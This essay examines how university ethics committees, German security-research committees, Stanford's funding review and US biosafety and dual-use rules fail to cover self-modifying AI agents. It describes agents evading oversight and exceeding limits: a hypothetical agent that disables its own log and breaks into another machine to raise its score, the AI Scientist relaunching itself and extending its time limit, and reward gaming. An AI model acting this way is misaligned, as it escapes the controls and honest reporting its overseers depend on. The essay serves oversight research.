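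The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator, "whether professional or student", obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses them. The definition also covers a living individual if the investigator obtains, uses, studies or generates private information or samples that identify the person. Interaction includes any communication, and intervention includes changing the person's environment for the research. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) has the same definition.

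The student's project counts as research because it is a systematic investigation meant to add to general knowledge. It falls outside the rule because it has no human subjects, since her agent solves public exercises and she records facts about programs. If she also asked ten classmates to work with the agent and studied how they reacted, they would be human subjects. The rule could then apply, even though the agent, its network access and its chance of escaping the sandbox would be the same.

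Even when a study has human subjects, an IRB weighing its risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule's example is an effect on public policy. This limit sensibly stops a committee from blocking a study of immigration just because its members fear what politicians would do with the findings, but it also excludes most misuse from review. If volunteers help test a hacking agent, for example, the IRB should not consider whether criminals might later use the published version, because their crimes would be an effect of applying the knowledge.

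The instruction on long-range effects wouldn't stop an IRB from discussing the risk that an agent might copy itself to a stranger's server during the experiment, because such an escape wouldn't involve anyone applying knowledge gained from the research. But the criteria for approval concern risks to subjects, and the server's owner isn't a subject.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that IRBs such as Stanford's decide a project isn't human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm and not human behaviour, so most AI research never reaches them. Some scholars have proposed a broader reading of "human subject", but few universities had adopted it by 2021.

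The Common Rule's procedures would suit risky AI experiments better than its scope does. An IRB can approve a project, require changes, reject it, or suspend it later. Researchers must get approval before changing a project, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. University officials may stop an approved project but can't overrule a rejection. Each IRB needs at least one member from outside the university and one whose main interests aren't scientific, and it may invite experts, who don't vote. Heads of federal agencies may extend some or all of the requirements to other research they fund. An agency could therefore apply these procedures to research on self-modifying agents, but it would have to write new criteria, because the existing ones concern human subjects.

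### Three projects near the boundary

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, would notice sabotage. Under invented names, they submitted a few small repairs that each fixed a minor fault but introduced a security flaw. The researchers said they warned the maintainers before anyone merged the flawed code.

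The researchers hadn't asked the university's IRB beforehand because they didn't think they were studying people. They asked after critics objected, and the IRB decided that the project was not human research. The researchers argued that they had studied the process of accepting repairs and had collected no personal information. That is a possible but strained reading of "about whom", because they had communicated with particular people, deceived them and recorded whether those people noticed.

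In April 2021, another member of the group sent in repairs that looked worthless, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, announced that he would refuse contributions from the university. The computer science department suspended the line of research, and Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper from a leading security conference. The IRB's decision had protected neither the researchers nor the volunteers, who then had to re-examine hundreds of earlier contributions from Minnesota, most of them honest.

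The same problem could arise with a coding agent. While the agent works on saved copies of old bugs, it affects no one, but once its operator lets it submit fixes to live projects, people outside the experiment have to read them. A committee that accepted the Minnesota argument would also conclude that this experiment involves no human subjects.

The University of Zurich's experiment clearly fell within what ethics committees review. From November 2024, researchers there used AI models to write comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their opinions. They posted well over a thousand comments without telling the forum's members. Some comments were written in the voices of invented characters, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In part of the experiment, the researchers used another model to estimate a person's age, sex and politics from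 earlier posts so that the comment could appeal to them personally.

A faculty ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the forum's rules. This advice was not binding. The forum's moderators said that the team later switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

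The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and announced stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish. The committee had noticed the main problems a year earlier. But it could not enforce its advice, and nobody checked whether the team ran the experiment the committee had reviewed.

The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments and drafts papers, raises the question of control more directly. Sakana AI built it with academic partners, including the University of British Columbia. In 2025, the team submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at the ICLR conference, with the organisers' agreement. The organisers told reviewers that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew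 it before publication, as planned.

The University of British Columbia's ethics board approved this test. It was reasonable for the board to check the effect on reviewers, who would spend time on AI-written papers without knowing which ones they were. But its approval would have been equally appropriate if the AI Scientist had run without a sandbox. The team reported that in 2024 tests, an earlier version edited its experiment code so that the program kept relaunching itself, and at other times tried to extend its own time limit. These incidents harmed no reviewers, so a university with only a human-subjects committee would have had no reason to ask about them.

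### What applicants have to tell the committee

European universities don't follow the Common Rule, but some make a similar distinction. The University of Leeds' *Procedures and guidance* requires a faculty committee to review research with an ethical aspect. Using or developing AI tools doesn't in itself require a review. Leeds is reconsidering this rule and expects that some types of AI research may need a full review in future.

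The Technical University of Munich (TUM) always requires approval for research involving people. Its ethics committee approves 80–90% of submissions in the first round. Of about 850 submissions in 2023, around 150 had nothing to do with medicine, and the university has since set up a subcommittee of up to ten voting members for such projects, which include work on autonomous driving and the use of personal data to train AI. The subcommittee looks at a project's method and at its possible consequences for people, animals and the environment, which is a broader task than an IRB's. If the student applied, which nothing obliges her to do, damage to someone else's computer would hardly count as a consequence for the environment, but it might count as a consequence for people.

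Two universities have recently asked for more detail about AI. In TU Dresden's *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz in Forschungsvorhaben* (2026), the ethics committee separates AI as a tool from AI as the object of research. A system is the object if the researchers develop, train, test or evaluate it, or try it out on people. Such a project may need a deeper review of data protection, ethics and regulation. This is the right distinction, and it would put the student's agent in the more demanding group. However, Dresden mostly asks what kind of data the system processes, where, and who receives it. Applicants also have to name the model's version and explain how people check its results. The version number would be out of date within hours for an agent that produces a new version of itself in every round.

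The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* comes closer. Since May 2026, Michigan's application form has included questions about AI, and its list of examples includes agents that carry out several steps with external tools and systems that adjust over time in response to feedback. Researchers should state whether a system is "static, adaptive, or operates with limited human oversight". They should also explain how they will monitor its performance, including gradual changes, and how they will handle errors.

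These are good questions for any self-learning system, but Michigan asks them only about studies of people. It also asks them for a narrower reason than keeping the system under control. An adaptive chatbot might start giving participants worse advice halfway through a study, so the IRB wants to know how the researchers would notice. Michigan doesn't ask what the system can access, whether it can rewrite its own instructions or who can stop it.

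The university also requires approval before a study changes its use of AI, but it doesn't explain whether this includes changes the system makes to itself. If it does, an adaptive system would need a new approval each time it learns. Otherwise, the system could end up far from what the IRB approved without anyone breaking the rule. A researcher could avoid the problem by describing the permitted range of changes in the original application, and an IRB would be wise to ask for that.

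### A German checklist tested on the overnight experiment

ZEVEDI, a centre for responsible digital technology in the German state of Hesse, has written a more ambitious guide for ethics committees, *Zur forschungsethischen Begutachtung von KI-Forschungsprojekten* (2025). It sets out 26 criteria for AI research and, for most of them, specifies when a committee should demand improvements or refuse approval. The guide concentrates on computer science, which it says has little tradition of research ethics in Germany. It also rejects the argument that basic research raises no ethical questions, because even an abstract method has to work with particular data or uses.

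The student would have to document how her data and algorithms interact, explain the limits on predicting and reproducing the system's behaviour, and include tests of whether that behaviour repeats. If the run needed a lot of computing, she would have to account for it. She would also have to consider dual use, including uses that threaten peace, fundamental rights, democracy or the environment, and make such uses less likely where she can.

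The answers could be excellent and still omit the danger, because ZEVEDI treats unpredictability mainly as a defect in research quality. The student could meet the criterion by repeating her run five times and reporting how much the scores vary, even if every run ended with an agent that had disabled its own log. ZEVEDI does address controllability, but as a legal requirement for future products. A project close to the market may be harder to justify if its product could never meet European law. The student isn't developing a product, so this requirement doesn't address her need for a controllable agent tonight.

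The checklist would need only a few additions to be useful for such projects. A committee could ask which parts of itself the system may change, what it can reach over the network and how the operator stops it. ZEVEDI's standard response, a request for improvements, would suit these questions well, because a student can usually close a network connection more easily than she can redesign her study.

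ZEVEDI describes ethics review in Germany as voluntary in principle, although funders and journals often demand it. TUM likewise reports that pressure for approval in non-medical research comes especially from grant providers and journals. Funders and journals have no influence over a self-funded experiment whose results go straight to a public code repository, so even a perfect checklist wouldn't bring such an experiment to a committee.

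### How universities came to question their own committees

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) described many of these gaps before agents that edit their own code were common. The institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, reviewed the literature, held workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts. It identified six challenges for ethics committees.

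Many committees lacked money, expertise and training, and their members were often unpaid volunteers. Their principles came from medical research, where a doctor meets a patient, and were hard to apply to a person whose photograph was one of millions in a dataset. Principles written for AI research were still emerging, and committees used them inconsistently. Projects with several partners could go through several reviews with different standards. Committees reviewed a project once, before it began, although many harms became visible only later. Company committees kept their procedures and decisions largely secret.

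Even a committee with jurisdiction can miss problems if it lacks expertise. The institute pointed out that controversial image-recognition studies, including work that claimed to identify people's sexuality from pictures, had passed institutional ethics review. Simply sending self-modifying agents to the same committees would be a poor solution, because members who don't know what a scaffold is are unlikely to notice that an agent can write to its own monitoring program.

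For such agents, the single early review is the most serious of the six challenges. The institute recommended several reviews for high-risk projects, for instance one when researchers collect data and another when they publish. The student's project would similarly need two decisions, one on running the agent in a sealed container and one on publishing the evolved scaffold.

The University of Oxford's central research ethics committee began a review of the university's arrangements in 2023, and in March 2024 it helped organise a half-day workshop for researchers and committee members. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, report that the participants debated whether AI is so unusual that it needs its own ethical rules. They mostly thought that it does not, and that the existing procedures and the familiar principles of doing good, avoiding harm, respecting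 people's choices and being fair still applied.

Their main doubt was about autonomous AI. If an opaque system learns on its own from data and experience, and the researchers can't understand its outputs, it may be unclear who is responsible for the results. Some participants replied that researchers accept that responsibility when they decide to use such a system. This reply resembles the tracing condition in the theory of meaningful human control, and it seems right about responsibility. But knowing who is responsible doesn't help to stop a program, and the workshop's discussion of autonomy didn't go beyond responsibility.

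The participants also warned against treating all AI research as dangerous. Oxford gives low-risk projects a quicker review, often by the committee's chair and secretariat, and sends high-risk ones to the full committee. A project that uses AI to turn its findings into art shouldn't have to wait for the full committee just because it uses AI. This is a good objection to a rule triggered by any mention of AI, but a rule triggered by an agent's ability to change its own code wouldn't apply to the art project.

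The workshop led to seven recommendations:

1. Sort the types of AI in research and write criteria for high and low risk.
2. Set up a panel of specialists to advise the committees.
3. Train committee members.
4. Work with the public on clear explanations for participants.
5. Keep a register of studies that develop or use AI.
6. Try out a "rolling review" for projects likely to change a lot.
7. Evaluate that trial.

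By the time the article appeared, Oxford was setting up the panel and the register, and was monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would help. The register matters because a university can't judge how many reviewers it needs without knowing how many self-editing agents its researchers run. But the register would have to include projects that never apply for ethics review, since those are the ones at issue.

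Rolling review suits projects that change over months, for example when a better model comes out between approval and the start of a study, but it is too slow to follow a self-editing agent. TUM's committee takes 4.5 days on average to respond to a new submission, which is quick for a committee. Liu and colleagues' agent went through 24 rounds in about 40 hours. At the committee's pace, reviewing every round would take 108 days. To oversee such an agent, a committee would have to approve limits in advance and have a program enforce them during the run.

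Who should sit on such a committee is also an open question. Brenneis, Gehring and Lamadé (2024), in *Zwischen fachlichen Standards und wilder Innovation*, considered German projects that combine medicine with new data methods. Having a medical committee and a technical committee each review its own part doubles the work, and their opinions may contradict each other. If a project fits neither committee, both may miss a danger that is visible only when the parts are considered together. Brenneis and colleagues therefore prefer a single committee with mixed expertise from the start. Their evidence is limited to a few cases from their own experience, which they disguised because committee work is confidential. The argument applies well to agents, because a security expert could judge the sandbox and an AI researcher the agent, but someone also has to ask whether this agent could get out of this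 sandbox.

The documents differ in how near they come to the question of control:

| Source | Autonomy or learning during use | Self-modification | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Leeds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| TUM | Autonomous driving, as an example | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| TU Dresden | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| University of Michigan | Applicants describe it, in studies of people | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
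| ZEVEDI | Limits on predicting behaviour | No criterion | Only controllability of future products |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Not among the six challenges | Not among the six challenges | Not among the six challenges |
| Kerasidou and colleagues | Discussed as a problem of responsibility | Not discussed | Not discussed |

None of the four universities in the table has a published ethics rule that names uncontrollable AI. The sample is small and covers only three countries, so other universities may have such a rule. Committees may also ask good questions that their published guidance doesn't mention. Outside the committees' own rules, Arizona's computing policy addresses autonomous agents, and China's compulsory ethics review covers controllability.

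### Stanford's review as a condition of funding

Bernstein and colleagues designed Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to cover risks to society, which IRBs leave out. A Stanford AI institute that awards research grants agreed not to release funds until applicants had completed the review. Microsoft Research had reviewed wider social effects since 2013, but such programmes were rare. Checklists and drop-in sessions reached only the researchers who chose to use them.

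Researchers first submit a statement, usually about a page long, with their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then state a principle for reducing each risk and explain how that principle affects the design of their project. The second part became necessary because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. In the student's case, it would not be enough to say that the agent will probably not escape. The statement would need a design decision that somebody could check, such as giving the container no network connection.

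The institute first judges the proposals on scientific merit and forwards those it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. Each gives a private score from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned) and writes comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, and then either recommends a project or asks the researchers to respond. Its chairs handle this exchange by email or in a meeting. The panel then makes its recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision. The design also includes a yearly check as part of the grant report.

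In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and 10 of the 35 small "seed" grants (29%), or 16 proposals overall (about 39%). Three of the seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal, though the scheme changed or delayed some projects.

The panel raised risks that researchers had missed in 26 of the 35 seed projects. Dual use was a common subject, appearing in 10 of the researchers' statements and 8 of the panel's responses. For example, one team proposed AI models for satellite images and noted that authoritarian states might use them for surveillance. Panellists objected that naming this risk did nothing to prevent it.

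Loss of control was not among the 14 themes that Bernstein and colleagues found in the statements and responses. The closest was error by a tool or its user. But the panel did catch a fault closely related to the gamed score in the Darwin Gödel Machine. One large project planned an AI tutor that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the tutor could earn its reward most easily by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those most at risk of dropping out. Philosophers and sociologists can evidently find a badly chosen goal if somebody explains it in plain language, but they would need a specialist's help to judge whether a container is secure.

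Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and all of them were willing to go through the ESR again, though 37% of those who had not had to respond to the panel would repeat it only if it were compulsory. Of all respondents, 58% said that the ESR had influenced the design of their project, compared with 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond.

These answers show that the review made many researchers think without losing their support, but not that it made any project safer. Researchers may count a change of wording as an influence on design, or credit the review with a change they would have made anyway. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete part of their project they had changed. One of the four had rebuilt the research question around privacy, which is a substantial effect. Six thought it was too early to tell, five saw no change,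 and one said the advice had come after the data were collected.

The sample probably also makes the scheme look more effective than it is. Everyone in it had received a favourable recommendation, and a few had applied to the programme because of the ethics review. If all the researchers on the 12 projects that didn't respond had felt no influence, the share who felt influenced would fall from 58% to roughly 38%. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand. In a stronger test, reviewers would compare plans from before and after the panel's feedback, alongside plans from similar projects that got no feedback, without knowing which projects had gone through the panel.

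Evidence on conference ethics checks, which come much later, has also been thin. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds in 2021. ICLR's organisers screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. Earlier studies hadn't examined whether such checks changed the research itself.

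A university can intervene early through funding, but only in projects that need a grant. A laboratory could pay for a run like the Bristol team's from money it already has, and the student needs even less money if she uses a downloaded model on the university's cluster. A comparable condition on access to the cluster would cover her work.

Stanford's results are from 2020 and 2021, so they can't show whether the scheme still runs in the same form or whether researchers still view it favorably. A university that wants to copy the scheme should ask Stanford about both, and about how many hours panel members spend on each proposal.

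## Committees and rules for misuse and containment

Universities also have committees for research that could harm people outside the study. German committees consider whether someone could misuse a project's results, and biosafety committees check that organisms stay inside the laboratory. American funding rules restrict work that makes pathogens more dangerous. Most of these committees and rules come from biology, but computer scientists have faced similar decisions since at least 1983, when a doctoral student asked for permission to test a computer virus.

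Research like the student's can lead to at least three kinds of harm. Suppose she publishes the scaffold from her overnight experiment, and a criminal connects it to a stronger model and breaks into a hospital's computers. This is misuse, because a person set out to do harm and her work helped. If she instead mistypes a folder name and a test program deletes her colleagues' files, this is an accident, in which a hazard gets past a barrier by mistake. In a third case, the agent discovers that the answers to its exercises are on another machine and breaks in to get them because that raises its score. The agent searched for a way in, so the break-in wasn't a slip, but nobody intended it either. We can call this self-acting harm.

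A precaution against misuse may do little to prevent harm that an agent causes on its own. If the student keeps her code private, the criminal can't use it, but the agent can still break into the other machine. Similarly, a barrier that stops most mistakes may fail against a program that tries thousands of ways around it. Real incidents can also combine mistakes, misuse and harm by the agent itself. An agent might escape through a gap that an administrator left open by mistake, and criminals might then copy it.

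### Germany's committees for security-relevant research

The German system grew out of an international debate in 2011 over experiments on how easily H5N1 bird flu viruses spread. The German Research Foundation (DFG) and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, later set up a joint committee on security-relevant research. It supports local committees for the ethics of such research, known by their German initials as KEFs. *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, DFG and Leopoldina's guide for these committees, reports that more than 120 KEFs or similar bodies advised over 300 institutions at the end of 2025. At about a third of the institutions, a traditional medical ethics committee fills this role.

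Most KEFs have had little practice. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) reports at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, nine of which ended in an outright negative vote. That is about 16 cases a year nationwide, or roughly one per committee in eight years, though the surveys behind these figures may have missed some cases. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert also found that in many places the work was not yet a permanent process, and that committees often had no way to keep the expertise they gained.

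The guide includes a model statute, revised on 5 December 2025, which universities can adapt. Under the statute, research is security-relevant if it could produce knowledge, products or technologies that people could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Such research is "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and do considerable damage. "Directly" means without further substantial steps, and the committee has to consider the skills, equipment and time a misuser would need. By this test, software can be more worrying than a paper about a pathogen, because a reader of the paper still needs a laboratory, but someone who downloads a scaffold may only need a model to run it with.

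Researchers should apply before they start a project that might be security-relevant, or as soon as they notice the problem during the work. The chair's preliminary check should take no more than two weeks. If the project isn't security-relevant or its risks are minor, the committee can clear it by a unanimous vote. Otherwise a formal review begins, with an oral discussion and outside experts if necessary. This review should take no more than four weeks, except in special circumstances. The researchers can comment on the facts, read the experts' anonymized opinions, and submit opinions of their own.

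A KEF can also open a case itself if it hears about a security-relevant project, an advantage over the ethics committees that wait for an application. A cluster operator who noticed an agent practising break-ins could tell the KEF, which would keep the tip confidential. The researchers would then have to answer truthfully and hand over relevant documents, although they could refuse on the same grounds as a witness in a criminal case. The committee doesn't have to follow up anonymous tips. It normally gives researchers up to four weeks to send their documents, so a case it opens itself could last ten weeks, much longer than a self-editing run like Liu and colleagues'.

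The committee can clear a project, clear it with conditions, or recommend against it. Its decisions don't bind the researchers, because the German constitution protects academic freedom. But the university's leadership, which controls the rooms and computing accounts, receives a copy of each decision, so it knows if a researcher goes ahead against the committee's recommendation.

Researchers must tell the committee immediately about serious or unexpected risks that appear during a project, and the committee can then withdraw its approval or add conditions. This suits a self-modifying agent better than a single review at the start. But it depends on somebody noticing the risk, and the student in the earlier example took four hours to notice that her agent had altered its log.

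In the guide's list of questions for committees, DFG and Leopoldina decline to set general ethical criteria or "red lines" and want each case judged in its local circumstances. They have good reason to, since a fixed ban on writing attack software, for instance, would also stop people who test defences. But case-by-case judgement works best for committees that see many cases, and most KEFs see very few. Researchers also can't find out from the guide in advance what a committee would refuse. Even without general red lines, a committee that approves a self-editing agent has to set some for that project, because a program that stops the agent when nobody is watching needs an exact rule.

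### Whether a self-acting system fits the definition

The German definition depends on misuse, which requires someone to commit it. The model statute puts the words "by third parties" in brackets, and a footnote explains that researchers can also be misusers. The footnote then lists individuals, groups and states as outsiders who might act on their own authority. An AI agent that breaks into a server to raise its score is none of these. A lawyer could perhaps argue that the agent "misuses" the tools its operator gave it, but this stretches a text that is plainly about people.

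The student's project might reach a KEF anyway, because a program that gets better at writing software may also get better at breaking into computers, and criminals could use it. The committee would then have to decide whether the project is ethically defensible in other respects, and could discuss the container and the stop button. But this is an unreliable way to get control reviewed, because an agent that is useless to criminals could still delete other people's data, and its operator would have no reason to apply to the committee.

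The duty to report unexpected risks is worded more broadly. It covers any serious or unexpected risk to the protected goods, such as property and health, and doesn't mention misuse, so an agent's escape would count. But the duty appears among the rules for formal review, so it probably binds only researchers whose project is already before the committee.

A KEF must also open a case whenever the law requires an ethics committee to assess a project's safety and no other body is responsible. If a future German law required such an assessment for self-modifying systems without assigning it to another body, the KEFs would have to do it, including those that are really medical ethics committees. The model statute requires at least one lawyer and one member from ethics, philosophy or theology, but no one with computing expertise.

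Friedrich-Schiller-Universität Jena uses broader wording. Its *Leitfragen zur Prüfung von Vorhaben im Kontext sicherheits- und umweltrelevanter Forschung* quote a principle that members of the university share responsibility for the consequences of scientific knowledge as well as for its possible misuse. Damage by an escaped agent is such a consequence, even if nobody misused the agent. However, according to the next paragraph, risks exist "in particular" where third parties could directly misuse the results, and the question that guides the committee's final assessment is only about third parties. The committee could consider harm that an AI system causes on its own, but its checklist wouldn't prompt it to do so.

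Jena also sets a higher threshold for probability. The national guide has researchers consider whether they can rule out that their work is security-relevant, while Jena has them consider whether it is likely to be. A student who thinks an escape is improbable but possible would have reason to ask for advice under the national wording but not under Jena's. The national test is too broad, however, because hardly anyone can rule out that useful software will help somebody do harm. A workable rule would need Jena's broad idea of harm and a threshold between "likely" and "can't be ruled out".

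### American rules on dangerous biological research

American policy starts from what an experiment could produce. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It combined and replaced several earlier policies, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. Under the older rules, according to UC San Diego's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC)*, a university reviewed work that involved any of 15 agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus and anthrax, and might have one of seven worrying effects.

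The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* summarises the 2024 policy's two categories. Category 1, dual-use research of concern, covered projects that used a listed agent or toxin, could reasonably be expected to produce one of eight outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment, and that the university or the funder thought could be used to cause harm. Category 2, for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, had no fixed list. It covered any pathogen that researchers might make capable of spreading widely and uncontrollably among people.

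A PI who thought a project might qualify took it to the university's institutional review entity (IRE), a committee that weighed the risks against the benefits and developed a plan to reduce the risks. The federal funder then reviewed the plan. For category 2 projects, officials who didn't report to the head of the office that might pay for the work did this review. They could approve a project only if no less risky method would work as well and the laboratory had shown that it could respond quickly to accidents and security breaches. Both conditions would be useful for AI agents. The student could get the same scientific result with the network closed, so she would have no good reason to leave it open.

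The policy also encouraged universities to review computational work, including work with AI, that could lead to models "directly enabling the design" of a dangerous pathogen or toxin. This review was voluntary, but the recommendation applied regardless of who funded the research. It could cover an AI model that designs viral proteins, but not the student's coding agent, however good the agent became at breaking into computers.

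On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that gives an organism new or stronger properties. The order also called for a replacement policy, but universities worked under the existing one for more than a year. Harvard Medical School warned researchers in *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* that the order took precedence over implementing the 2024 policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued two notices under the order in May and June 2025, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

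The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dates from 20 July 2026 and drops the list of agents. Research on any biological agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. The government won't fund such research. If a project only has the potential to produce one of these outcomes, a single national review body has to check it first, normally within 90 days.

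Principal investigators (PIs) must declare in writing whether their proposal falls under the definitions, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. If a project turns out to meet the definition after it has started, the PI must stop immediately and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. A researcher or university that violates the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to universities, and universities that receive such funding have until 16 January 2027 to set up a review body with at least five life-science experts. Funding remains suspended until the guidance and the review bodies exist.

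The new policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the designed organism. Unlike the old policy, the new one doesn't encourage universities to review the models used in this work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a group of government agencies will instead monitor how AI and biology develop together. This monitoring may help the government revise its rules, but it won't stop a particular experiment.

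Both American policies select projects by what the organism might become, so they cover both deliberate misuse and accidental release. AI rules could do the same. The 2026 policy also takes a middle course on probability. It counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it technically possible but highly unlikely. Jena's checklist would have been better if it had asked about outcomes that meet this standard.

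### Reviewing language models like pathogens

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2023, Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed adapting the American framework for dual-use research to language models. They thought its criteria could be redefined for these models, and that this would make people more aware of what the models can do to society.

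Some of the biological outcomes have plausible counterparts in software. Easier spread corresponds to an agent's ability to copy itself onto new machines, and resistance to treatment corresponds to its ability to keep running after a stop command. Evading detection corresponds to what the student's agent did when it stopped logging failed commands. A researcher could state in advance whether an experiment might strengthen any of these abilities. Unlike the German definition, such criteria would cover both misuse and harm an agent causes on its own.

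AI abilities are hard to separate. A virologist can usually say which property of a virus an experiment changes, but almost anything that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at attacking software. A rule against improving a model's ability to attack software would therefore cover much of a computer science department's ordinary work. That ability also depends on the scaffold, meaning what people connect to the model, so a reviewer who assessed only the model or only the scaffold could underestimate what they can do together.

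A 90-day review is tolerable for a virus that nobody else has, but it may also be too slow for an AI model. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight models are only about 90 days behind the closed ones, so anyone might be able to download a comparable model by the time reviewers finished. The American rules also work through federal funding for the life sciences, but companies train the strongest models with their own money. The government acknowledges the same gap in biology, where it would need new legislation to stop dangerous work in all private laboratories.

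The new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research gives a further reason for caution. According to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will support. If virologists can't agree on what "dangerous" means for viruses they have studied for decades, computer scientists are unlikely to agree on what it means for abilities they discovered last year. The proposal looks most promising for narrow cases, such as models that design pathogens or agents that researchers train to attack networks. For language models in general, it would probably produce either a very large number of applications or a form on which everyone answers "no".

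### Biosafety committees and graded laboratories

Containment means the physical, technical and organisational barriers that keep a hazard inside the laboratory. In American biology, institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) oversee it. They originated in guidelines that NIH introduced nearly 50 years ago for recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have combined from different sources. An IBC has at least five members, including two from outside the institution. It assesses the risk of an experiment and decides which precautions the laboratory must take, and some experiments can't start without its approval.

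The precautions come in four biosafety levels (BSL), each of which adds to the one below:

| Level | Typical organisms | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Ones that don't normally make healthy adults ill | An open bench, hand washing, basic protective clothing |
| BSL-2 | Ones that cause moderate disease, such as salmonella | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could splash or create a fine spray |
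| BSL-3 | Ones that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of doors, and air that flows only into the laboratory |
| BSL-4 | Ones that are often fatal and have no good treatment, such as Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply, in an isolated part of the building |

Reporting duties also rise with the biosafety level. NIH's (2026) comparison of old and proposed rules shows that laboratories must currently report significant problems within 30 days. At BSL-2, they must immediately report any clear contact with the organism, and at BSL-3 and BSL-4 they must do so even if contact was only possible. Universities could sensibly treat near misses in AI research the same way. They could ignore a blocked connection attempt by a harmless agent but require a report if researchers had trained the agent to break into networks.

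NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the old guidelines with a policy on all research with biohazards, and to reduce the paperwork for low-risk work. NIH accepted comments until 19 October 2026. If an institution receives any NIH money, the policy would apply to all such research there, whoever pays for it. A similar condition for AI would require review of research that has no grant, such as the student's experiment, which Stanford's funding review did not cover.

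Biologists sort organisms into risk groups by how dangerous they are, and use the group as the starting point for choosing precautions. NIH also wants advice on how useful this remains when researchers alter an organism's genes, because the altered organism may no longer belong in its original group. Self-modifying AI agents raise the same problem, because an agent's original test results may no longer apply after it edits itself.

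IBCs are concerned mainly with accidents. The locks and access lists in a high-level laboratory also deter thieves, but an IBC's main task is to keep researchers and their neighbours from catching something. Taken together, the German and American arrangements leave one column nearly empty:

| Scheme | Misuse | Accident | Self-acting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEF model statute | Yes | As an unexpected risk in a project under review | As an unexpected risk in a project under review |
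| Jena's rules | Yes | Possibly, as a consequence | Possibly, as a consequence |
| U.S. policy of 2024 | Yes, for biological agents | Yes, for biological agents | No |
| U.S. policy of 2026 | Yes, for biological agents | Yes, for biological agents | No |
| Biosafety committees | Only in part | Yes, for organisms | No |

### Three earlier cases from computing

In November 1983, Fred Cohen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, thought of a program that would insert copies of itself into other programs. His supervisor, Leonard Adleman, suggested calling it a virus. By Cohen's account in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984), he wrote one in about eight hours, and within a week he had permission to test it on a shared university computer.

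He took precautions that a committee might well have demanded. The virus did no damage, it left traces so that he could find every copy, and it could infect a program only when he carried out the step by hand. In effect, a person approved each copy. Under the strictest reading of the 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a self-editing agent would need similar approval. In all five trials, the virus gave him full rights over the system in less than an hour, and once in under five minutes.

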